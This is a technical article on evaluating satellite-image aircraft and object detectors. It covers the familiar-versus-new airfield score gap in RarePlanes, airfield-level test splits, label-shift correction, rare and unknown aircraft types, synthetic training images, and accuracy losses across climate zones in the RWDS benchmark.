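In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten divided the test images by whether the training set included the same airfield on another day. The mean F1 scores in the table are estimates, based on the assumption that the overall score of 0.44 is roughly an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by number of images.

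| | Familiar airfields | New airfields |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 30 | 45 |
| Test images | 47 | 117 |
| Images per location | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Mean F1 (estimated) | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Van Etten reports that the score was 43% higher at familiar airfields, a gap of 3.5 standard deviations. If that figure is right, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Van Etten estimated the errors by bootstrapping (scoring many random resamples of the test set) but does not say whether the resampled units were aircraft, images or airfields.

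This matters because aircraft at one airfield share the same ground, light and haze, so they are not independent evidence. If each airfield contributes m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The test set has about 99 aircraft per airfield. If the resampling drew individual aircraft, a correlation of 0.05 between results at the same airfield would make the true variance about six times as large as the estimate, and the gap would shrink from 3.5 standard deviations to about 1.4. If it drew whole images, at about two per airfield, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the gap to about 2.8. These figures are only a guide because mean F1 is not a simple average. Resampling whole airfields would have been safer.

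The gap also varied by aircraft type. Most types gained only marginally from a familiar airfield, while a few, such as the Chinese Xian H-6 bomber, gained much more. If 11 of the 15 classes gained 0.05 each, for example, the other four would have to gain about 0.5 each to produce the average gap of 0.17. The 43% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular type, and a few bases where the high-gain types are common may account for most of it.

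### What could cause the gap

The detector may have learned features of the aircraft's surroundings. H-6 bombers are large aircraft that operate from a limited number of bases. If one of those bases is in the training set, its aprons could help predict the aircraft type, just as grass helped predict the vehicle type in the radar experiments.

The detector may also have been trained on images of the same aircraft. Van Etten used different days for training and testing, but an aircraft in storage or awaiting repair can stay in one spot for months. The detector would then be recognising a particular aircraft in a particular place, with the same paint and neighbours. Memorising either the aircraft or the ground would raise the score at familiar airfields but not elsewhere.

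A difference in the number of aircraft per image can also produce a gap, even if the model has memorized nothing, as it did between the busy airport and the small strip. Suppose the detector finds 32 of 40 H-6s at familiar airfields and 32 of 40 at new ones, and wrongly reports an H-6 once in every five images at both. With 47 images of familiar airfields and 117 of new ones, F1 is 17% higher at the familiar airfields (0.79 versus 0.67).

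The mix of aircraft types probably differed as well. Van Etten made some types rare in training by placing most of their examples in the test set, and each image went entirely to one set or the other. New airfields may therefore have held more of these rare types. Averaging over classes removes part of this effect, because every type has the same weight in both groups. Some of the effect remains because an unfamiliar fighter can also produce a false detection of another type. For example, the detector often confused Su-27s with MiG-31s.

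Finally, the new airfields may have been harder, with more haze, more snow or more tightly parked aircraft. Nobody assigned the 75 locations to the two groups at random, so the groups could differ in any of these ways.

The small training set may have made all kinds of memorising more likely. Among the 14 named types, real training examples ranged from 6 for the MiG-29 to 236 for the Chengdu J-7. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) describes a survey with only 80 gas plumes, where F1 was 0.75 with a random split of image tiles and 0.41 when training and test tiles came from different places. The study attributes the inflated score to models memorising persistent features of sites that were flown over repeatedly. In another survey, F1 was 0.80 even with places kept apart, which the study takes as a sign that the data was large and varied enough.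 A detector with thousands of examples of each aircraft type might show a smaller gap than Van Etten found.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most useful comparison would change the training set and keep the test images fixed. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) did this with images from cameras on farm vehicles. The researchers trained some models without any images from the test site and others on a split that included the site in both the training and test sets. They tested both groups on the same 322 frames, so a harder site could not explain the difference in results.

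For aircraft, a developer could train one detector with other-day images of an airfield and another without them. The second would need replacement images with similar numbers of the same aircraft types, or it would also be at a disadvantage from having less data. Other comparisons could then narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Familiar airfield, for any reason | Detectors trained with and without the airfield, scored on the same images |
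| Ground and buildings | Networks trained to name the type with the aircraft blanked out, tested at familiar and new airfields |
| The same parked aircraft | Recall for aircraft that stayed in place since the training image and for aircraft that arrived later |
| Number of aircraft | Recall per type and false detections per square kilometre, instead of F1 |
| Harder sites | One detector trained on none of the 75 airfields, scored on both groups |

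The last comparison takes only one extra training run. Suppose a detector trained on none of the 75 airfields scored 0.45 on the 30 "familiar" ones and 0.39 on the other 45. Differences between the sites and their aircraft would then account for about 0.06 of the 0.17 gap, and familiarity for the other 0.11. If the detector scored the same on both groups, familiarity would probably explain nearly the whole gap.

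Van Etten's result shows that a detector's average score can depend heavily on which airfields are in the test. It is weaker evidence that the detector memorised surroundings, because Van Etten reported none of these comparisons.

### Holding out whole airfields

Van Etten used a stricter split before RarePlanes existed. In *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018), all test images came from different regions than the training images, to penalise a detector that had learned too much about the background. The aircraft test set had only 74 aircraft in four images. It also changed both the region and the aircraft type, since the training set contained only airliners and the test set included small personal aircraft.

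Recent research on runway detection follows the stricter practice of keeping training and test airports separate. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of simulated views from landing aircraft, puts about half its airports in the training set and the rest in the test set. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) uses real images taken from approaching aircraft and splits the airports into 95 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Both involve detecting runways rather than parked aircraft, seen from a low angle rather than from orbit.

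Aircraft studies have been slower to separate training and test airfields. The 2025 comparison of transformers and convolutional networks kept the original RarePlanes split, so its scores also combine results from familiar and new airfields. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) divides the HRPlanesV2 images into 79% for training, 13% for validation and 8% for testing, which doesn't guarantee that the test airfields are absent from the training set.

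The same question applies to a commercial detector that two RarePlanes researchers later built with colleagues at the satellite company Planet. *Aircraft Detection at Planetary Scale*, by Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues, reports an F1 of 0.82, with more than 800 image pairs split 85% for training and 15% for testing. Planet's *Technical Specification* describes the test set as globally distributed, but such a test set can still consist of airfields that also appear in the training images.

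RarePlanes allows a fairer test, because each scene has a location number and IQT encourages users to make their own splits. A developer could divide the 112 locations into eight groups of 14, train on seven groups and test on the eighth, then repeat until every group has been tested. This takes eight training runs, but it tests every airfield with a model that wasn't trained on it. The test should include tiles without aircraft, because an analyst searching a new airfield has to look at those too.

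Location numbers may not be enough to separate two sites that overlap. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* groups images by whether the ground they cover overlaps, instead of by the distance between their centres. This is safer for large airfields, because two images centred several kilometres apart can show the same apron.

Development choices can also favour familiar airfields. If a developer picks the confidence cut-off using tiles from the training airfields, it may be too high for new ones, where the detector's confidence scores are lower. The validation airfields should therefore differ from both the training and the test airfields, as they do in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*.

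Holding out an airfield is a mild test if nearby airfields remain in the training set. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested vehicle detectors on aerial images of New Zealand and Utah, with one whole area of each collection held out. On the held-out Utah area, detectors trained on Utah images scored at least 25.7% higher in AP50 than those trained on New Zealand images. The image sources differed as well as the landscapes, so distance alone may not explain the gap. A developer planning to use an aircraft detector in a new country should hold out whole countries.

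The results should then be listed separately for each airfield. An average recall of 90% over ten airfields could mean 90% at each, or 95% at nine and 45% at the tenth, and the difference matters to an analyst responsible for the tenth. Separate results also show how uncertain the average is. If recall typically varies by 15 percentage points from one airfield to another, the average over ten airfields is uncertain by about 11 points either way. With all 112 RarePlanes locations, the uncertainty would be about 3 points.

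## Rare and unfamiliar aircraft types

Holding out whole airfields tests how well a detector works at new locations. The aircraft can also change, even at an airfield in the training set. When one squadron replaces another, a known type can become more or less common. Some types are so rare in available images that a detector trains on only a handful of examples, and there may be none of a newly built fighter.

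These situations need different remedies. If the mix of known types changes, arithmetic on the detector's probabilities can correct for it. A type with few examples needs more or better training images. If a type has no examples, the best answer a detector can give is "unknown". A bomber with tyres laid across its wings is a different problem, because the type is in the training data and only its appearance has changed.

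### When a known type becomes more or less common

A change in the mix of aircraft types is called label shift if each type still looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of Su-27s and MiG-31s, two Russian fighters, gives an aircraft a 70% probability of being a Su-27. That probability is too high at a base where nine in ten of these fighters are MiG-31s.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type given an image is proportional to P(x|y), how often that type produces such an image, times P(y), how common the type is. Label shift changes only P(y), so it is enough to divide out the old frequency and multiply by the new one. *Shift Happens* gives the correction as

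P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · w(y) / Σ P_old(y′|x) · w(y′), with w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

The sum runs over all classes and makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. For the fighter in the example:

| | Su-27 | MiG-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Frequency in training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frequency at the base | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of new to old frequency | 0.2 | 1.8 |
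| Probability × ratio | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Corrected probability | 0.21 | 0.79 |

From the image alone, the odds are still 7 to 3 that the aircraft is a Su-27, but MiG-31s outnumber Su-27s at the base by 9 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where a classifier's results should change during an outbreak because the disease has become more common.

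The correction needs accurate initial probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, so *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating them first. If the classifier had given the Su-27 a probability of 99% when the evidence justified only 70%, the corrected figure would be 92% instead of 21%, and the label would still be wrong.

It also needs a good estimate of the new mix. An analyst who knows which squadrons a base hosts may be able to provide one. Otherwise, software can estimate the mix from the classifier's own output, as in the earlier example with airliners and light aircraft. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) does this while the classifier is in use, then reweights its output. An error in the estimate carries through to the result. If the user put the share of Su-27s at 30% instead of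 10%, the corrected probabilities would be 50/50.

The correction reduces the total number of errors, which may not be what a user wants. Where Su-27s make up 1% of the fighters, the evidence in an image has to favour a Su-27 by more than 99 to 1 before the aircraft is more likely to be one. The 70/30 aircraft would have a corrected probability of 2.3% of being a Su-27. An analyst watching for the arrival of Su-27s could review every aircraft above 2%, accepting that most will be MiG-31s.

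The formula fails for a type that is absent from training. The type's old frequency is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and the detector has no output for that type. The formula still divides all the probability among the known types, so if the aircraft in the example were a new fighter, both the 70/30 and 21/79 splits would be wrong.

New types also distort the estimated mix. Suppose the base has 10 Su-27s and 90 MiG-31s, and 20 fighters of a new type arrive. If the classifier labels all the new ones as Su-27s and makes no other errors, the estimated share of Su-27s rises from 10% to 25%. The corrected probability that the 70/30 aircraft is a Su-27 then rises from 21% to 44%.

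### When a type has only a few examples

In Van Etten's RarePlanes experiments, the training set had 6 real MiG-29s and roughly 1,100 real aircraft in the class "Other", odds of nearly 190 to 1. A network trained to minimise average loss learns these odds as well as the aircraft's shapes. Before any rebalancing, it would label an aircraft a MiG-29 only if the image contained very strong evidence for that type. The label-shift correction can undo the effect of the odds, but it can't make up for having only six training examples, perhaps on similar ground and in similar light.

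Van Etten published a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true type received each label. For many types, the detector often missed the aircraft or labelled it "Other". The Yak-130, a Russian jet trainer, resembles many of the 85 types in the "Other" class. The detector scored lower on Su-27s than their number of training examples would suggest, mainly because it confused them with MiG-31s. Both aircraft have two engines and two tail fins, and both are about 22 metres long, or about 60 pixels in these images.

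The number of training examples for an aircraft type was a poor predictor of its score. Van Etten fitted a straight line to the results and found an R² of 0.08 for a detector trained on real images and 0.11 for one also trained on synthetic images, meaning that the line accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores in each case.

This is weak evidence that the number of examples doesn't matter. The two values correspond to correlations of about 0.3, and with only 15 classes, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. All the named types were also rare, with at most 236 examples, so the results can't show what several thousand would do. A straight line may also fit badly if going from 6 examples to 50 helps more than going from 186 to 230. The results do suggest that a type's resemblance to other types matters a good deal, so a developer deciding which types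 need more images should look at the confusion matrix as well as the counts.

### What synthetic images add

Developers can render labeled images of a rare aircraft from a 3D model. Van Etten trained detectors on seven combinations of real and synthetic data. The synthetic data contained 1,595 aircraft, most of them of the rarest types.

Adding 969 synthetic tiles to 2,086 real ones raised the mean F1. Replacing the synthetic tiles with 969 rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of real tiles, chosen for their rare aircraft, worked about as well. The best detector was trained on the real tiles, these copies, and synthetic tiles restyled by CycleGAN, a network that learns to make images from one collection look like those from another. Its mean F1 was 0.44, against 0.39 for the best detector trained only on real images. Each figure has a standard error of 0.02, so the gain is about two standard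 deviations, which Van Etten notes is modest for the best of seven attempts.

The MiG-29's F1 score rose far more, to over 20 times its earlier value, after the restyled synthetic images were added. F1 can't exceed 1, so the earlier score must have been below 0.05. A detector that finds one aircraft out of 80 with no false detections has an F1 of about 0.025. Finding 27 of the 80, again with no false detections, would raise that about twentyfold, to 0.5. This would be a real improvement, but the detector would still miss or misname most of the MiG-29s.

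A few types may also account for most of the overall gain. A rise of 0.05 in the mean of 15 classes means that their scores rose by 0.75 in total. If the MiG-29 went from 0.025 to 0.5, it alone would account for nearly two thirds of that, and Van Etten also reports very large improvements for the Yak-130 and Su-27. On those figures, the other twelve classes gained little on average.

The MiG-29 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic images, because the better detector also trained on more tiles (4,024 versus 3,055). Van Etten trained a control on 4,024 real tiles, including more altered copies, but compared results for individual aircraft types only with the detector trained on the smaller set. More copies of the same six aircraft would probably have helped less than new renderings, though a direct comparison would be better evidence.

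Shermeyer and colleagues ran a larger test when they introduced RarePlanes. Their synthetic collection has 50,000 images of 15 simulated locations, rendered in a game engine with varied weather, light and vegetation. They trained Faster R-CNN on real images, on 45,000 of the synthetic images, or on those 45,000 and then about 10% of the real ones. All the test images were real. The table gives scores, averaged over five runs, for finding aircraft alone and for both finding aircraft and sorting the civil ones by size.

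| Training images | Finding aircraft, mAP | Finding aircraft, AP50 | Sorting by size, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic | 54.9 | 87.0 | 35.9 |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real images | 69.2 | 95.3 | 63.1 |

The detector trained only on synthetic images found most of the aircraft, but it also mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. It reached 75% of the mAP achieved with real training data for detecting aircraft, but only 53% for classifying them. Telling classes apart depends on finer details, which the renderings may not reproduce well enough.

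Adding a small share of real images recovered most of the loss. For large civil aircraft, mixed training scored 66.5, about a point below the 67.7 from training on real data. For small civil aircraft, it scored 56.7, still 10 points below the 66.7 from real data.

The synthetic images' contribution to the 69.2 is uncertain because Shermeyer and colleagues didn't report a detector trained on the same 10% of real images alone. If that detector had scored 65, the 45,000 renderings would have added about 4 points. The test also included no rare classes, so its result is about saving labelling work on common aircraft. Van Etten's per-type scores are more relevant to rare ones.

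### Types missing from part of the library

A developer may have images of every type but lack some types in some conditions. Shaya tested this with ATRNet-STAR, the airborne radar images of civilian ground vehicles. In the hardest version, a network trained on images taken with the radar looking down at 15° and 60°, then had to identify vehicles at 60°. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had 230 at 15° and none at 60°. Shaya ran the test four times, withholding the 60° training images of a different ten types each time, so that every type was withheld once.

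| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on those 30 types | Missing types' images given one of the 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

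At the widest gap, adding images at 60° for the other 30 types cut accuracy on the missing ten from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the missing ten to one of the other 30 types, compared with 75% if it had guessed evenly among all 40. Only about 1.5% went to a wrong type among the missing ten.

The likely reason is that every training image at 60° showed one of the 30 types. The change of angle alters shadows and radar echoes in all the images, and the network can learn to associate these changes with the 30 types. This association then makes it less likely to identify other types correctly at 60°, much as unfamiliar ground did in the background experiments. When no type has training images at 60°, the network can't learn to link the angle with particular types.

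The loss of accuracy appears only in the scores for the missing types. Average accuracy across all 40 types at 60° rises from 22.4% to about 54% when the 30 types get their images, so the developer would seem to have improved the network.

These vehicles were missing from the training images at only one angle, so the network still had an output for each of them. It would have no output for a wholly new type, so it would assign every image to a known type and accuracy would be zero. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the published figures show which vehicle the network chose, not how confident it was. The experiment also covers only three pairs of angles.

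The same thing could happen with aircraft if, for example, a developer added snow scenes showing only some types. A table of which types have training images in which conditions would show these gaps. Shaya suggests doing this kind of check with the known viewing angle, and passing an image to an analyst when a candidate type has no training images near that angle.

### Letting a detector answer "unknown"

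Open-set recognition is the task of naming known types while marking everything else as unknown. An ordinary classifier can't do this because of the way it produces probabilities. It first computes a raw score z for each class, then converts the scores with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves nothing for "unknown". A Su-27 might get raw scores of 6.0 for Su-27, 4.5 for MiG-31 and 4.1 for a third type. An unfamiliar aircraft that matches all three less well might get 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Softmax turns both sets into 73%, 16% and 11%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. A cut-off on the highest raw score could therefore separate the two aircraft, but a cut-off on the probability would not.

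Adding an "Other" class doesn't solve the problem. Van Etten's "Other" covers 85 specific types, and a new fighter may look more like a Su-27 than like any of them. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) criticises FAIR1M, a large public dataset, for listing "other-airplane" at the same level as the Boeing 737. A detector trained on such labels learns "other" as one more aircraft type.

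A more common approach is to measure how far an object lies from the known types. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (Saeed, Bin Atif and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on groups of three satellite or aerial images, two of one aircraft type and one of another. Training moved the matching pair closer together in the network's feature space and the third image further away. The method then labels an aircraft as novel if it is too far from all stored examples, and otherwise gives it the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It reached an F1 of 0.936 for separating known from novel aircraft and 0.861 for naming types.

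Each image in that test already showed a single aircraft, so the method didn't have to find it. Saeed and colleagues also used some novel types to choose the distance cut-off, which a user can't do for an aircraft nobody has photographed. They had to clean the dataset first, because it contained errors such as C-130 transports labelled as DC-4s. In an open-set test, an error like that can put a supposedly novel type into the training data under another name. They also equate known aircraft with friends and novel ones with foes, but an aircraft that is new to the training set can belong to anyone.

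A detector can also mistake an unfamiliar aircraft for background. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024) tested this in *OSAD* on Chinese satellite radar images with a resolution of about 1 metre. They trained detectors on five aircraft types and tested them with up to three more.

Their detector, also called OSAD, changes the usual design in two main ways. The stage that proposes regions learns to score boxes by how well they fit an object, not by whether the object belongs to a known type. OSAD uses high-scoring boxes that match no labelled aircraft as training examples of possible unknowns. It also learns a prototype for each known type, which is the average of that type's examples in feature space. If an object is too far from every prototype, OSAD labels it unknown.

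In a test with 40 images of known aircraft types and 80 of unknown types, an ordinary Faster R-CNN gave known-type labels to 108 unknown aircraft, while OSAD did so for 64. The test set appears to have held about 340 unknown aircraft, so Faster R-CNN mislabeled roughly a third and presumably missed most of the rest. OSAD's AP was 18.4% on unknown aircraft and 94.5% on known types. Faster R-CNN's AP on unknown aircraft was 0 because it has no "unknown" label, so the number of mislabeled aircraft is the fairer comparison.

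A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. PROSER, another open-set method in the test, reserves an extra output for unknowns. Its AP on unknowns was 17.3%, almost as high as OSAD's, but it misnamed 110 of them, slightly more than Faster R-CNN did. OSAD is a much better choice for a user who mainly wants to avoid false identifications.

Xiao and colleagues also found that OSAD did worse on unknown types that had appeared unlabelled in the training images. Training treats anything unlabelled as background, so it can teach a detector to ignore those aircraft. Annotators should therefore draw a box around every aircraft, even one they can't name.

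On a second radar dataset, OSAD's AP on unknown types never exceeded 7.9%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that poor image quality was the cause. The choice of classes may also have contributed. "Other" was one of the known types and the held-out types were airliners such as the Airbus A330, so labelling an A330 "other" was reasonable but counted as an error in the test.

Open-set detection was already well studied in optical images, and Xiao and colleagues describe their work as the first on aircraft in radar images. Dang, Cai and colleagues later used the outlines of objects to pick out possible unknown aircraft during training (*Edge Information Extraction Based Open-Set Airplane Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, 2025). They report better detection of unknown types than existing methods on both an optical dataset, MAR20, and a radar dataset.

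### New types at new airfields

Most of these tests change the aircraft type but not the kind of image. In practice, an unfamiliar aircraft may appear at an unfamiliar airfield. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests unfamiliar categories and unfamiliar kinds of image together, using classifiers that label whole images. Only 37 of its 189 categories are objects and the rest are scenes, so the results are indirect evidence about aircraft detectors.

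In one study, models were trained on 94 categories of satellite image, and each method was tested on how well it separated these from other categories. Simple methods, such as cut-offs on the highest probability or the highest raw score, did well, and the probability cut-off beat most methods that needed special training. Performance fell by about 20–30% on images with different resolutions, heights or viewing angles, and by 30–40% on images from another type of sensor. The methods often marked familiar categories as unknown because the images looked different. At a snow-covered airfield, a detector with the same weakness could report many ordinary airliners as new types.

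Even a low rate of false alarms matters when new types are rare. Suppose a detector marks 95% of new types as unknown, along with 5% of familiar aircraft. If one aircraft in 1,000 is new, the detector will raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one. The F1 of 0.936 reported by Saeed and colleagues comes from a test in which new aircraft are far more common than that, so it is a poor guide to the number of alarms at a working airfield.

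A description would be more useful to an analyst than the label "unknown". RarePlanes includes labels for ten attributes of each aircraft, including wing shape, wingspan, type of propulsion and number of engines and tail fins. A detector trained on these could report an unfamiliar aircraft as a swept-wing jet with two engines and two tail fins, and an analyst could compare that with reference books. This would narrow the possibilities but would not always identify the aircraft. For example, a Su-27 and a MiG-31 both fit the description, and their wingspans differ by little more than a metre, or three to four pixels.

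## Six detectors moved between climate zones, and whether broader pretraining helps

When a detector moves to another part of the world, the vegetation, soil, roofs and roads change along with the airfield, and some kinds of object become more or less common. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) measured how much accuracy six detectors lost when trained on one climate zone and tested on another. Their benchmark, RWDS, uses real satellite images and averages scores over many kinds of object, with no separate figure for aircraft.

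### Three climate zones from one dataset

The images come from xView, a public collection from around the world with 0.3-metre resolution and labels for 60 object classes. Al-Emadi and colleagues used each image's coordinates to look up its Köppen climate zone, and kept images from the tropical, dry and temperate zones. They dropped any class with fewer than 30 examples in a zone, which left 16 classes.

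They then trained each detector on one zone at a time and tested it on all three. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, TOOD and DINO learn a fixed list of classes. Grounding DINO and GLIP also take text as input, and both had already been trained on large collections of images paired with text. All six ran with their default settings.

Al-Emadi and colleagues summarise each result as a performance drop, the share of accuracy lost through training elsewhere:

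Performance drop = 100 × (mAP_home − mAP_away) / mAP_home

Faster R-CNN scored 7.7 mAP out of a possible 100 on the temperate test images after training on temperate images. It scored 3.5 after training on tropical images and 3.3 after training on dry ones, an average of 3.4. The performance drop is therefore 100 × (7.7 − 3.4) / 7.7, or 56%.

All three scores come from the same test images, so harder images can't explain the drop, although they could in Van Etten's comparison of familiar and new airfields.

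### Why the scores are so low

A home score of 7.7 would be too low for most purposes, but it is low partly because the mAP here includes strict IoU thresholds and many objects in xView are tiny. A typical car covers about 15 by 6 pixels, so a box shifted one pixel sideways has an IoU of 0.71 and fails at the 0.75 threshold. When only the 0.50 threshold counts, Grounding DINO's home scores rise from 12.9 to 27.9 in the tropical zone, from 10.8 to 21.5 in the dry zone and from 13.1 to 28.1 in the temperate zone.

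The classes are also hard to tell apart. Ultralytics' *xView Dataset* lists pickup trucks, utility trucks, cargo trucks, trucks with a box and trucks with a flatbed separately. Because mAP weights every class equally, a detector with an AP of 30 on four classes and 0 on the other twelve would have an mAP of 7.5.

The comparison is valid despite the low scores, but they limit what we can conclude from it about aircraft. An airliner in these images is over 100 pixels long, and a detector that only has to find it starts from a much higher score. Its percentage loss between climates could be much smaller than that of a detector that has to tell types of truck apart.

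### What each detector lost

The table gives the performance drop after training on one other zone, averaged over the two possible zones, and after training on both together.

| Detector | Tropical test images | Dry test images | Temperate test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 47% → 36% | 20% → 13% | 56% → 47% |
| Mask R-CNN | 49% → 37% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 46% |
| TOOD | 49% → 39% | 22% → 19% | 52% → 42% |
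| DINO | 49% → 38% | 17% → 16% | 49% → 40% |
| Grounding DINO | 42% → 33% | 7% → 12% | 46% → 29% |
| GLIP | 36% → 24% | 7% → 6% | 41% → 31% |

Every detector lost more than a third of its score on tropical and temperate images when it was trained on only one other zone. The dry zone looks much easier to move to, since Grounding DINO and GLIP lost only 7% there. Training on two zones instead of one reduced every loss except Grounding DINO's on the dry zone, which rose from 7% to 12%.

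### Why the dry zone's small drop is misleading

A performance drop is small if the away score is high or if the home score is low. The dry zone has 43,272 training objects, a little over a third as many as either of the others, so a detector trained there may simply have learned less. The supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* makes it possible to check this, because it gives a score for every pairing of training and test zones. These are the results for Grounding DINO:

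| Training images | Training objects | mAP on tropical | mAP on dry | mAP on temperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 117,265 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Dry | 43,272 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Temperate | 124,717 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| The two zones not in the test | 160,537 to 241,982 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| All three | 285,254 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 12.9 |

On dry images, the detector trained on temperate images scored 11.4, while the one trained on dry images scored 10.8. GLIP also scored higher on dry images after training on temperate images (9.2) than after training on dry ones (8.8). The supplement's statement that accuracy always falls outside the training zone is therefore wrong for these two detectors.

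Adding the other two zones to the training set raised Grounding DINO's score on dry images from 10.8 to 13.8 but hardly changed its scores on tropical and temperate images when the same was done for those zones, so the dry baseline was evidently weak. Against a baseline of 13.8, the average away score of 10.0 would be a loss of 28%, still smaller than the corresponding 44% and 45% for the tropical and temperate zones. Dry images may be somewhat easier for a detector trained elsewhere, but by much less than the published 7% loss suggests.

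The tropical and temperate training sets are nearly the same size, so swapping them gives the fairest estimate of how much a change of zone reduces performance. Grounding DINO's performance fell 37% on tropical images after training on temperate ones, and 45% when the zones were reversed. Across the six detectors, losses ranged from 32% to 48% on tropical images and from 38% to 55% on temperate images.

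Climate may not account for all of that. Al-Emadi and colleagues describe dividing the images to balance the number of objects in each class, without regard to location. A zone's training and test images can therefore show the same town, which may raise the home score, as familiar airfields may have done in the RarePlanes tests.

Al-Emadi and colleagues mention that, besides weather, the zones differ in architecture, wealth and settlement patterns, and they treat the whole difference as covariate shift. But the mix of classes probably changes too. *A large-scale climate-aware satellite image dataset for domain adaptive land-cover semantic segmentation* (2026), which covers land-cover mapping rather than detection, reports that images from four climate zones differed in how common each class was, as well as in texture, colour values and object shape.

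### What a second training zone adds

Adding a second training zone raised Grounding DINO's average away score on the dry zone from 10.0 to 11.0, even though its percentage loss grew. The loss grew because the home score rose more, from 10.8 to 12.5, as the home detectors also had a second zone to learn from. Comparisons of training methods by performance drop should therefore include the away scores as well.

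The comparison with an average also slightly overstates the benefit of adding a second zone. A developer who already has temperate images needs to know how much adding tropical ones would change the score. For Grounding DINO tested on dry images, adding them lowered the score from 11.4 to 11.0. Across the six detectors, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Al-Emadi and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

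The benefit is clearer on temperate images. Every detector scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher after training on both other zones than after training on the better of the two. The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the quantity here. Grounding DINO scored 6.9 after training on the dry set and only 7.2 after training on the tropical set, which has nearly three times as many objects. Combining the two sets raised its score to 9.3.

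Adding images from the target zone helped even more. When trained on all three zones, the same detector reached 12.9 on temperate images. For a developer with a limited labelling budget, images from the place of use are likely to help more than a similar number from a third region.

Training methods designed to help models generalise to unseen regions have not worked well so far. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* compared recent ones and found them about equally weak, though it tested them on whole scenes instead of objects.

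### Wrong names, false detections and missed objects

Al-Emadi and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of three detectors trained on tropical images and tested on dry ones. Misclassification was the main cause of lost accuracy for all three. The second-largest cause was false detections on the background for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and missed objects for Faster R-CNN. In the example images, detectors trained on other climate zones missed buildings that the detector trained on the same zone found.

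This fits Van Etten's experience with RarePlanes, where finding aircraft was much easier than identifying their type. The causes of the climate loss are less certain, because Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO also often assigned the wrong class when trained and tested on dry images. Isolating the effect of the move would require subtracting, for each error type, the errors made on dry images after dry training from those made after tropical training. The analysis also covers only the move from tropical to dry, and the dry zone had the smallest losses.

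Box placement also seems to get worse. On temperate images, Grounding DINO's score fell 41% at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and 53% at 0.75. Wrong classes and missed objects alone should produce losses that are closer together, although small objects are harder to fit at the stricter threshold in any zone.

### Floods and hurricanes

Two more parts of RWDS use satellite images of buildings after disasters. The detector has to find each building and label it damaged or undamaged.

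For floods, Al-Emadi and colleagues swapped training images between India and the United States. Grounding DINO scored 31.3 on American images after training on American ones and 10.8 after training on Indian ones, a drop of 65%. Faster R-CNN fell from 25.5 to 1.8, or 93%. On Indian images, Grounding DINO fell from 6.7 with Indian training to 3.3 with American training. Training it on both countries gave 31.2 on American images and 6.9 on Indian ones, almost the same as training on the home country alone, so the other country's images apparently added little useful data.

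The last part compares four hurricanes in North America: Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew. Although these events are much closer together than India and the United States, Grounding DINO lost 56% to 75% when trained on only one other hurricane. Geographic distance is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector will transfer. Training on all three other hurricanes reduced the loss on Florence from 56% to 29%, but on Harvey only from 75% to 71%.

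The share of damaged buildings in the training images also differs greatly between hurricanes: 21% for Florence, 35% for Michael, 50% for Harvey and 82% for Matthew. Apart from any change in appearance, this label shift would tend to make a detector trained on Matthew report too much damage after Florence. Al-Emadi and colleagues didn't try correcting for the shift, so how much of the loss a correction could recover is unknown.

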